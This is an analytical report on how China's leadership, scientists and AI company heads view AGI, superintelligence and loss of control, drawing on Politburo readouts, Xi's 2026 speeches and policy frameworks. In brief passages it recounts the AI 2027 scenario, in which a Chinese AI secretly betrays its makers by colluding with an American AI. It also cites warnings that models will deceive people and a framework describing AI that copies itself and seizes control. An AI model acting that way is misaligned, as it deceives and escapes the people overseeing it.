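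Outsiders can only infer what Zheng said in his lecture from his career. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* notes that he started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and the slides from his 2023 talk on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence are public. Helen Toner of CSET writes in DigiChina's forum on the session that he doesn't work in the areas of AI that were booming. She takes his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in those areas.

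ChinaTalk draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same biography. Both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI have spoken about its dangers, and Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. But that paper appeared in 2021, three years after his briefing, so it is poor evidence of what he told the leaders. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology has caused disasters before, but most engineers would agree with that. Neither argument from his career is strong. A vision researcher can still talk about AGI, and Zheng did so publicly three months after the April session, placing it in a future stage of AI, according to *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025).

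### What is in the readout

The readout's headline calls for self-reliance, an emphasis on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development. Xi wants China to use its "new whole-of-nation system". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing for DigiChina, describes this as strong state support combined with reliance on the market for breakthroughs. Xi asks for concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, so that China controls the whole system its AI runs on.

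Xi also admits to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, according to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, an English version that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, provides alongside the Chinese original. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), another English translation, omits that sentence, so its readers see Xi tell the country to face "disparities" but don't learn what they are.

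In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo links the passage on chips to a growing sense among Chinese leaders that Washington meant to race to AGI and use it for a decisive advantage. If he is right, the Politburo had at least thought about AGI as something its rival wanted. This is plausible, but Xi mentions neither AGI nor the United States in the readout, so Triolo is relying on his general knowledge of Beijing.

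The emphasis on applications is easier to document. Xi used similar phrases about needs and problems in 2018, but ChinaTalk points out that in 2025 the idea moved into the headline and opening summary. Xi lists China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a huge market, all of which help a country put AI to use. Loke concludes that China thinks it can win through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Xi's words support her on adoption, but they don't show that he considered a race to AGI and rejected it.

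Costigan, in the same forum, infers the opposite, that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and reasonably safe. Part of her evidence is Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift", an expression that American AI companies also use. In Chinese, however, Xi's phrase refers to the paradigm of scientific research (科研范式). He is asking scientists to use AI to change how they work, and a chemist who screens compounds with a narrow program would already be doing that.

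The seventh paragraph, on risk, interested specialists most. Xi says that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. The Chinese text uses slightly different words for "unprecedented", 前所未有 (never existed before) for the opportunities and 前所未遇 (never encountered before) for the risks. He calls for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

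Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, point out in the DigiChina forum that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. Documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two, but this one gives it a paragraph. However, Xi had already asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2018, and the government's ethics guidelines of 2021 and its emergency plan of February 2025 contain mechanisms like the ones he listed. Wagner and Zhou conclude that he amplified an existing policy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expects regulation to follow soon. ChinaTalk is more cautious, because the Party had promised a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024 and had so far produced little.

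It is unclear which risks Xi had in mind. Monitoring, warnings and emergency teams would be suitable responses to an AI system that escapes its operators' control, but also to a wave of deepfake fraud or a power grid failure. ChinaTalk sees a similarity to documents that the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at a summit in Paris. One of the association's aims was to set warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its members may have influenced the wording of the readout, but if so, the drafters adopted the idea of early warnings without mentioning catastrophic risks.

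Singer believes that another of Xi's phrases, his description of AI as a "public good", comes directly from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk notes that those scientists were talking about AI safety, which benefits everyone because it prevents disasters that cross borders. Xi applies the phrase to AI itself, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries acquire it, so even if he borrowed it, he used it to make a different argument.

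Xi doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence in the readout. Toner adds that he also leaves out generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents, which makes the omission of AGI less revealing. The Politburo surely knew about language models by April 2025, when DeepSeek was famous and Chinese regulators had been writing rules for such models for two years. The drafters evidently preferred general terms, and they could have left out a discussion of AGI just as they could have left out one of DeepSeek. The readout fails the first of the four tests of engagement, which is mention. Its call for monitoring is a form of action, but monitoring also makes sense for ordinary software.

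### How Chinese deliberation reaches the public

Government offices quickly repost the readout. Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, for example, reproduces the Xinhua text. State television also shows the meeting, and people who follow Chinese politics study the footage. Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter, noted that General He Weidong was missing from the footage of the AI session and took his absence as another sign that he was in trouble.

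The next source is commentary, in which Party newspapers and Xinhua explain what a leader's words mean, as *People's Daily* did for general AI in 2023. Commentators may use livelier language than the leader, but they seldom go beyond what he said. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), on a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026, raises the question of how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think. It praises Xi's proposals and repeats the April 2025 formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response, but does not answer the question.

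Study guides pass the approved texts on to officials, teachers and students. Beijing Institute of Technology's guide for May, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), puts the readout third on a list of twelve required texts, which also includes a report of Xi planting trees. It lists an article by Gao Wen about Xi's statements on AI as optional. The Party was also openly teaching a subject that Xi had not named in the readout. Beijing Normal University's weekly digest, *理论学习周报* (2025), included a *People's Daily* article on 12 May about promoting China's large AI models.

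The fullest texts appear last, in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, if they appear at all. Gore cites a speech on Marxist economics that Xi gave to a study session in November 2015, which came out in August 2020. With the same delay, the full text of his April 2025 remarks would appear in early 2030. *Qiushi* may also print only an extract, as it did in February 2026 with a speech on the economy from the previous December, according to Xinhua's *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《当前经济工作的重点任务》* (2026).

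Xinhua's summaries can leave out what Xi says about risk. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, a speech to a January session that *Qiushi* published in June, Xi (2026) names technology getting out of control (技术失控) among the new risks. Xinhua's English summary of the article, *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published*, mentions only the need to secure "both development and security". The April 2025 readout is also a summary, so Xi may have been more specific about risk at that session than Xinhua reported.

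Ministries, research institutes and Xinhua's own reporters write internal reports for the leadership that outsiders rarely see. The lecture and the half hour of discussion are also closed to outsiders. These are the places where a leader would be most likely to ask whether superintelligence is possible and what China should do about it.

### Censorship and the AI 2027 scenario

What Chinese censors allow other people to say about AGI might offer a clue to the leadership's views. AI 2027, published about three weeks before the study session by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, provides a test case. It describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The Chinese government gathers its researchers around a fictional company called DeepCent and steals an American model. The Chinese AI later betrays its makers in secret negotiations with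 an American one. The scenario also includes the possibility of a coup against the Communist Party.

Chinese writers covered the scenario within a day, and the original website was accessible in China without special software. An article headlined "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" appeared on WeChat and then on two mainstream news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. The article covered the possibility that superintelligence might take over the world, but its timeline contained nothing about China. On the video site Bilibili, one account posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The clip included a debate about an intelligence explosion but ended before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment.

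Chinese people could read and write about superintelligence. The editing concentrated on China's part in the story, but people could still discuss some of that too. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, covered chip restrictions, alignment and rivalry with the United States, and drew about 155,000 views. A blogger who called the scenario a "science fiction article" retold the parts about stolen models and Taiwan, but his post had only a couple of dozen views two weeks later.

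The uneven censorship of foreign forecasts is only weak evidence that Beijing didn't yet regard AGI as a sensitive matter of national security. If it had, censors might have blocked the forecasts consistently and given the media a standard version to repeat. But Chinese censors worry most about material that could bring people onto the streets, and few of these posts had much of an audience, so censors could have left them alone whatever the Politburo thought of superintelligence. It is also unclear who made the cuts. A cautious writer might remove a coup from his summary to protect his account, without instructions from anyone. A change over time would be stronger evidence of Beijing's view, for example if articles about superintelligence that had been online for years began to disappear together.

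### What silence is worth

China's top leaders said nothing in public about superintelligence before April 2025 or in the readout of that month's Politburo study session. How much we can infer from that silence depends on how likely they were to stay silent whatever their views. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders have seriously discussed superintelligence. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the public record would not mention superintelligence if they had, and a 95 per cent chance if they had not, because an official might occasionally use the word without much thought. Out of 1,000 cases, the leaders have had the discussion in 300, and there is no public mention in 210 of those. They haven't had it in the other 700, and there is no public mention in 665 of those. The leaders have therefore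 discussed superintelligence in 210 of the 875 cases without a public mention, or 24 per cent, so the lack of a mention lowers her estimate only from 30 per cent to 24.

In a more open system, silence would be much stronger evidence that no discussion took place. If only 10 per cent of such discussions left no trace in the record, 30 of the 300 would go unrecorded, and the chance that one took place despite the silence would fall to 30 in 695, or about 4 per cent.

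The American system is more open, but parts of it are closed too. Presidents receive classified intelligence briefings, the National Security Council meets in private, and some presidential directives on security have secret annexes. A president who says nothing about superintelligence in public may still have received briefings on it. However, US officials leak far more than Chinese officials do.

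An analyst could also overstate the evidence from China's silence by counting it repeatedly. If ten documents failed to mention superintelligence, and each were an independent observation with the odds above, her estimate would fall from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the study guide reprints the readout, and the commentator follows it closely. Ten documents that depend on one decision in one Party office provide little more evidence than one.

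But Chinese secrecy has limits. The leadership relies on millions of officials to govern and on companies to build most of the country's AI, and they can't carry out a priority they have never heard of. For this reason, Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) treats Politburo meetings and study sessions as a guide to the Party's authoritative line. Hart shows how that line spreads. Xi spoke to a study session about blockchain in October 2019, and in June 2021 two government agencies cited his speech in their policy on the technology. If Beijing had decided on a national drive for superintelligence, similar guidance would probably have reached provincial offices and university reading lists.

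The lack of public evidence is a stronger argument against a large secret programme than against private beliefs. Suppose a national drive to build superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of leaving no public trace. An analyst who began with a 30 per cent chance of such a drive should lower it to about 8 per cent after finding no trace. But a leader who worries about superintelligence, or wants a few scientists to watch for it, doesn't need to inform provincial bodies such as Zhejiang's transport department.

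The Politburo may publicly describe even its real priorities in language too vague for outsiders to understand at the time. In July 2023 it held a study session on "governance of military affairs", which sounds administrative. ChinaTalk points out that a purge of the armed forces followed, and that nine generals had lost their positions by the end of the year.

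## Chinese scientists and company heads who discuss superintelligence

Outside the Politburo, Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs discuss superintelligence by name. Some of the country's most respected computer scientists want governments to ban its development, while the heads of several AI companies hope to build it. A few of these people have lectured to the Politburo, met Xi or advised the State Council, so the leaders have probably heard of the idea despite their silence about it.

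Some Chinese experts do not take superintelligence seriously. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai write that people tend to dismiss it as hype from technological optimists or doomsayers. They add that those who criticize this attitude can cite scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, who considers superintelligence a real problem.

### The scientists

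Andrew Yao (姚期智), a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only Turing Award winner. In June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He also called for attention to "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival, in remarks that MIRI has collected. In October he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

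Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, signed too, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. He had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed the 2023 statement, and speaks about superintelligence more bluntly than either of them. In a July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, which is in MIRI's collection, he said that AI could cause human extinction and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. In March 2024 he said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. On a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe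 enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

Zeng's February 2026 interview is also evidence of what Chinese official media will print. His interviewer was a commentator for *People's Daily*, and the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily published excerpts. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is subtitled "Better slow than sorry", and its introduction mentions the call for a prohibition. The editors added a note that the views weren't necessarily the paper's own, but they evidently considered a ban on superintelligence fit to print, so it is hard to argue that the leadership treats the topic as taboo.

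The evidence about Xue Lan (薛澜), a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is thinner. MIRI writes that he, Yao and Zeng have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. But the only remark it quotes from Xue, made on the panel with Sanders, is that international agreements on AI are fragmented, which someone worried only about data privacy could also say.

Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, the two experts who have lectured to the Politburo on AI, are better known for technical work than for warnings. Gao's main contribution to the subject is the 2021 paper he co-wrote on the security risks of AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Zheng expects an AGI not only to process data but also to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, he argued that an AI system should take a broad objective, break it into tasks, act, and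 use the results to refine its own behaviour. Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a path to AGI in 2024 that combines general models with specialised ones.

Xue, Zeng, Gao, Zheng or Zhou may also have signed the October 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names only 19 of the roughly 65,000 signatories, so a scientist's absence from it is no evidence that he refused to sign. The newsletter lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI executives but doesn't give an employer. This could be Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, but the name is common.

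Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In its first statement, it asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Yao signed the first three statements, according to a participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

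Both men signed the most recent statement, which Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises. The declaration warns that people with little technical skill will be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. It mentions loss of control only as one of the challenges ahead. A scientist could sign it without believing that superintelligence is possible, which would be hard to do with the October 2025 statement.

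### The company heads

Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls superintelligence the ultimate goal, and in September 2025 he set out a theory of how AI would reach it. According to ChinaTalk, Wu believes that a system trained on a fixed stock of data can't go far beyond what people have already expressed, but that one working in the physical world would keep collecting new data. He expects such systems to eventually build their own training infrastructure, improve their own data supply and redesign their own models, becoming more intelligent with each cycle.

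Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), the founder of DeepSeek, chose AGI as his goal before the company existed. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", according to Fortune (2025). A month later, he told 暗涌Waves, "We're going to do AGI", in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He also told investors that long-term work on AGI came before maximising profit, according to meeting minutes leaked in July 2026 and reported in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

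It is less clear whether Liang worries about what he is building. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in those four hours. However, Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang and Tang Jie of Zhipu have recently discussed AGI in public, emphasizing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Founders have little reason to dwell on danger in front of investors and good reason to mention safety in public, so neither account is a reliable guide to Liang's private view.

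Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, convened the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of it. Tang told the audience that computers can store more than people, write programs with more complex logic than people can handle, and search faster. He said these abilities together might produce "so-called 'superintelligence'", which would perhaps exceed human capabilities "in certain areas". The usual definition sets a much higher bar, since chess programs have exceeded human capabilities in one area for decades. Zhang Peng similarly said in Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025) that superintelligence might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He called the concept too vague for a specific timeline.

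Other speakers at the summit discussed more powerful AI. Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), who heads Moonshot AI, quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. He said fear should not halt progress. Lin Junyang (林俊旸), the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, wanted AI that decides for itself what to do, but he saw danger in it. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he worried more about a model doing the wrong thing, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue, than about it saying the wrong thing.

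Company heads have a commercial motive to talk about AGI, because a company that may soon build it is worth more than one that sells chatbots. Zhang Peng gave an interview about his route to AGI shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and Wu's company rents out the computing power that AI developers need. But some of their statements go against their commercial interests. Just after the share sale, Tang told the summit that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. Zhang Peng played down superintelligence on the day his company released a new model.

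The commercial explanation fits Liang least well. DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years. When it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in 2026, Liang put in 20 billion yuan of it himself, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated.

### The route through the physical world

Many of these people expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, as a robot might learn to pour tea. Zilan Qian, who wrote the ChinaTalk article on self-improvement, finds much the same design in the work of company founders, professors and state-backed laboratories.

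The robot first needs multimodal perception, meaning a single model that takes in text, images, sound and perhaps touch. Written descriptions of teapots, for example, would not be enough for it to learn the weight of the one in front of it. Tang compares multimodal perception to the way the human brain combines the senses.

Next it needs a world model, a program that predicts how its surroundings will change if it acts. A language model predicts the next word, whereas a world model would predict how fast the tea will flow if the robot tilts the pot a little further. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026.

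The robot then pours the tea, which comes out faster than it predicted and runs over the table. The developers' software uses the difference between the prediction and the spill as a training signal to adjust the model, and the robot tries again. Zhang Peng calls this a closed loop. Researchers call AI that works through a body "embodied", and the hope is that enough of these loops, across enough tasks, will produce general intelligence.

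Chinese scientists differ on the role of embodiment in AI. Zhang Bo (张钹) pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s and gave the closing remarks at AGI-Next. He expects three stages, in which AI interacts first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world. Zhang Ya-Qin adds a biological stage after the physical one. Yao considers embodiment crucial but expects large models to remain the core of embodied systems. Song-Chun Zhu, the founder of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, hopes that AI will also develop values by learning from people in the physical world.

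The leading American laboratories mostly expect a different loop, in which AI recursively improves itself through software alone. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. This loop requires enormous numbers of chips but no robots.

Liang is closer to the Americans on this point. He told investors that world models were "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence, and that AI would solve robotics once it could improve itself. He thinks what models lack is a way to keep learning after training, and he admitted that his team doesn't yet know how to build one. Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at AGI-Next that self-learning was already happening gradually, because AI was writing much of the code it runs on.

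Chinese laboratories are also doing more of this work than their theories would suggest. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says one of its systems discovered over 100 new neural network architectures in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they are hiding anything, since automated programming is useful to any software company, whatever its managers believe about AGI.

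The embodied theory also suits China, which has plenty of factories and too few advanced chips. Lin estimated at AGI-Next that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said that serving existing customers used up most of his own team's supply. People in that position have a motive to believe that chips won't decide the outcome. American laboratories likewise have a motive to believe in their preferred route, which requires the chips they already own.

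### What this implies for dates

If AGI depends on robots, it will probably take longer. If a robot needs two minutes to fold a shirt, 300 robots working around the clock would make 216,000 attempts a day. Their owner could get more attempts only by buying more robots, because better software doesn't make cloth fall faster. A software lab, by contrast, can run its experiments on more or faster chips. Training on simulated shirts would speed up the robots' learning, but only to the extent that the simulation's world model is accurate.

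Chinese robotics companies don't expect quick results. Wang Xingxing, head of the robot maker Unitree, said in 2025 that a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT was likely in two to five years, according to Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*. A year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Wang's new estimate of two to three years at the fastest and "5 or even 10 years at the slowest", which moved the latest date in his range from 2030 to 2036. Even a breakthrough on that scale would be far from AGI, as the original ChatGPT was. Lin was somewhat more optimistic and expected exciting results from combining agents with robots over the next three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, is aiming for AI that can build its own successor in 2028.

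A Chinese leader who accepted the embodied theory could therefore be certain that superintelligence was coming and still see no need to hurry. He would support robots, factories and data collection, and ask researchers to explore general AI without a deadline. Beijing's published policy looks much like this, but it would look the same if the country's leaders had never considered superintelligence.

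### Those who put applications first

Other prominent Chinese experts think the country should concentrate on using the AI it has. Gong Ke (龚克), who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, considers bringing practical AI to everyone more important for China than chasing the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei (任正非), founder of the technology company Huawei, says that China applies AI to practical problems of development while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. In these remarks, neither man says that superintelligence is impossible.

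According to Qian, many Chinese specialists in AI governance believe that only DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, are really pursuing AGI. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that China treats AGI as a capability to build into the whole economy, whereas Americans treat it as the end point of technical innovation. In his essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The essay came out three months after the five-year plan that mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Lu may have overlooked the phrase, but more likely he reads it as general-purpose AI. If a Chinese professor who writes about AGI reads it that way, many officials probably do too.

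China's birth rate is low and its workforce is shrinking, so officials may support robots simply because they want machines that can do factory work and look after old people. Qian describes how researchers who want AGI present their work in the language of official programmes such as AI+. This may win them grants from officials who don't share their goal or don't know about it.

### Access and influence

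Gao and Zheng have the best-documented access of the scientists, because each lectured to the Politburo with Xi presiding. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him an important one. Yao, Xue and Zeng are also among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment considers the association's claim to have official support credible, but the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

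Among the company heads, Liang has met Xi. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) includes a state television image of the meeting. A national AI fund later contributed 1 billion yuan to DeepSeek's first outside funding round, giving the state a small stake in a company whose stated purpose is AGI. Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting in early 2026. Yan has said that AGI must be multimodal, but nothing suggests he said this to Li.

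Qian argues that such people have gradually gained influence over policy, based partly on similarities between their language and that of the 2026 five-year plan. The plan encourages "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), which Zhang Ya-Qin had discussed in a 2025 speech on AGI. It also calls for general and industry-specific models to develop side by side, which resembles Zhou's 2024 proposal. The second parallel is stronger evidence, because the State Council's 2017 plan had already listed swarm intelligence as a research field and Zhang may have taken the term from the planners. But the drafters could also have reached the same idea as Zhou by looking at what Chinese companies were selling.

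Her most direct example is Zheng's lecture to the Politburo. But the Party hasn't published the lecture, and his remarks on self-improving systems come from a conference three months later. Leaders may also choose advisers they already agree with, in which case policy would match the advice even if the advice had no effect. Influence would be easier to establish if a leader dropped an earlier position for an unusual idea soon after hearing it from an adviser.

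The experts who have spoken most plainly about superintelligence mostly have less well-documented access to China's leaders. Yao and Zeng have warned of human extinction, but their known connection to the leadership is through an association whose own ties to it are unclear. Gao and Zheng have addressed the Politburo, but neither is known for such warnings. Liang wants to build AGI and has been photographed meeting Xi, but the photograph doesn't show what they discussed.

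Xiao, who works on AI and security at Tsinghua, wrote in September 2026 that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI while governments have the power to act on it. She called for more systematic channels between experts and policymakers, which suggests she thinks the existing ones don't work well.

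## Xi Jinping's 2026 warnings about loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, giving its keynote for the first time. Outsiders had previously known his fullest remarks on AI mainly from summaries of Politburo study sessions. This speech was public, and the government released the full text in Chinese and English. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular.

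### What Xi said in Shanghai

Most of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) is about development and cooperation. Xi compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and makes four proposals, on openness, safety, cultural diversity and global governance. Outside the safety proposal, he discusses safety in a sentence or two.

Xi asks four questions before his proposals, and commentators noticed the first. The official English version is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese text that Xinhua released is 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？, or "When machines begin to think, how should humanity get along with them?" The word "begin" presents machine thought as a change in progress, which the English version omits. But Xi doesn't say that machines will think better than people, as a superintelligent machine would have to.

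In the proposal on safety, Xi says that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and should always be under human control. The Chinese wording about human control is almost the same as in China's 2021 ethical norms for AI and in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles that Xi launched in October 2023.

His phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is less familiar. *Neisheng* (内生) means arising from within, and *yansheng* (衍生) means derived. Arcesati thinks "inherent" might show concern about safety flaws in model design. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, compares the two terms with the Western distinction between AI that escapes control and AI that people misuse.

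The pair probably comes from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in September 2025. It sorts risks into inherent risks, risks that arise in applications, and derived risks. The inherent risks include familiar defects such as biased or unexplainable output, and the derived ones include effects on employment. A hospital program that misses tumours because its training data were poor has an inherent flaw, while the loss of radiologists' jobs to a good program is a derived effect. Loke's comparison fits Xi's words less well, because Xi mentions abuse and malicious use separately, later in the same passage. "Inherent" can still include a model that disobeys its developers, but it doesn't refer specifically to that problem.

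Xi then calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as he had at the Politburo's April 2025 session. Such a system could work against runaway AI. For example, developers might monitor whether a model can copy itself to another company's servers, warn the regulator if it succeeds, and have a rehearsed way to shut it down. Xi doesn't specify what to monitor or what finding would count as an emergency.

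The warning about loss of control comes near the end, and here the translation matters more. In the official English, Xi tells his international audience that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Chinese, he ties this need to the speed of progress, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures. People who fear superintelligence make a similar argument because they expect AI's abilities to grow faster than the means of controlling it, but an official in charge of self-driving taxis could say the same thing without that fear.

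Xi also wants to "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". This line appears in the proposal on cultural diversity, where his concern is that AI might erode the cultures of different countries. It could easily be mistaken for a reference to alignment, because it is close to what some alignment researchers say they are trying to do. "Humanity's common values" is also a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, which Beijing prefers to the "universal values" that Western governments invoke.

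Xi made specific promises only about help for other countries. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groups, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He announced no new laboratory, budget or deadline for preventing loss of control.

### How much of it was new

The Communist Party had promised to supervise AI safety two years earlier. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform that called for an "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度). The clause comes at the end of a paragraph on public safety, after disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity. The decision covers the management of generative AI separately, in a passage on governing the internet. Its drafters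 therefore seem to have been concerned with more than censoring chatbots, although they didn't say which dangers they meant.

The Party also issued a study guide to the decision. In it, the Party told officials to give up growth that sacrifices safety, keep AI controllable at all times, and regulate before trouble comes, according to The Economist's August 2024 article *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* Xi had reportedly edited the guide himself. The magazine treated the plenum as his clearest signal so far that he took seriously the concerns of "doomers", people who think AI may well destroy humanity.

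The evidence was weaker than the headline suggested. The guide's most sweeping claim, that AI will determine the fate of all mankind, closely resembles a line in the 2023 diplomatic initiative, so it may already have been a stock phrase. The call for controllable AI was not new either. Governments also want nuclear power stations to be controllable without expecting them to end civilisation, so the call does not by itself imply a fear that AI will.

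Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made a more practical case for safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He compared AI to a car, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. On this view, a government invests in safety so that it can develop AI faster. Xi made the same point in Shanghai when he said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Neither man suggested that some kinds of AI should never be used.

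Far more junior officials had already written about loss of control more explicitly. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, described AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles and linked it to human survival. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. But the committee that wrote it works under the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, so part of the Chinese state had described runaway AI fairly specifically nearly two years before Xi's speech.

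Xi used similar language in private on 30 January 2026, at a Politburo study session on "future industries". Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the lecture. In his closing remarks, Xi told officials to prepare for new risks such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data. The industries he named were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G. His warning about loss of control could therefore apply to engineered microbes as well as robots.

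The public didn't learn of this warning until *Qiushi* published the speech in June. Xinhua's January summary of the session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only a need to "guard against related risks".

At the same session, Xi also warned local governments against following fashions and burning money. According to Tom's Hardware, he had given officials the same message ten days earlier. He told the Politburo that leaders who don't understand new technology are like the blind men in the fable, who each touch a different part of an elephant. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been on technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023.

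On 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi addressed a national science and technology conference of about 4,300 people. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text. In the last of his six points, on ethics and safety, he says the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies is increasingly evident (日益显现). He asks for clear ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He doesn't mention loss of control.

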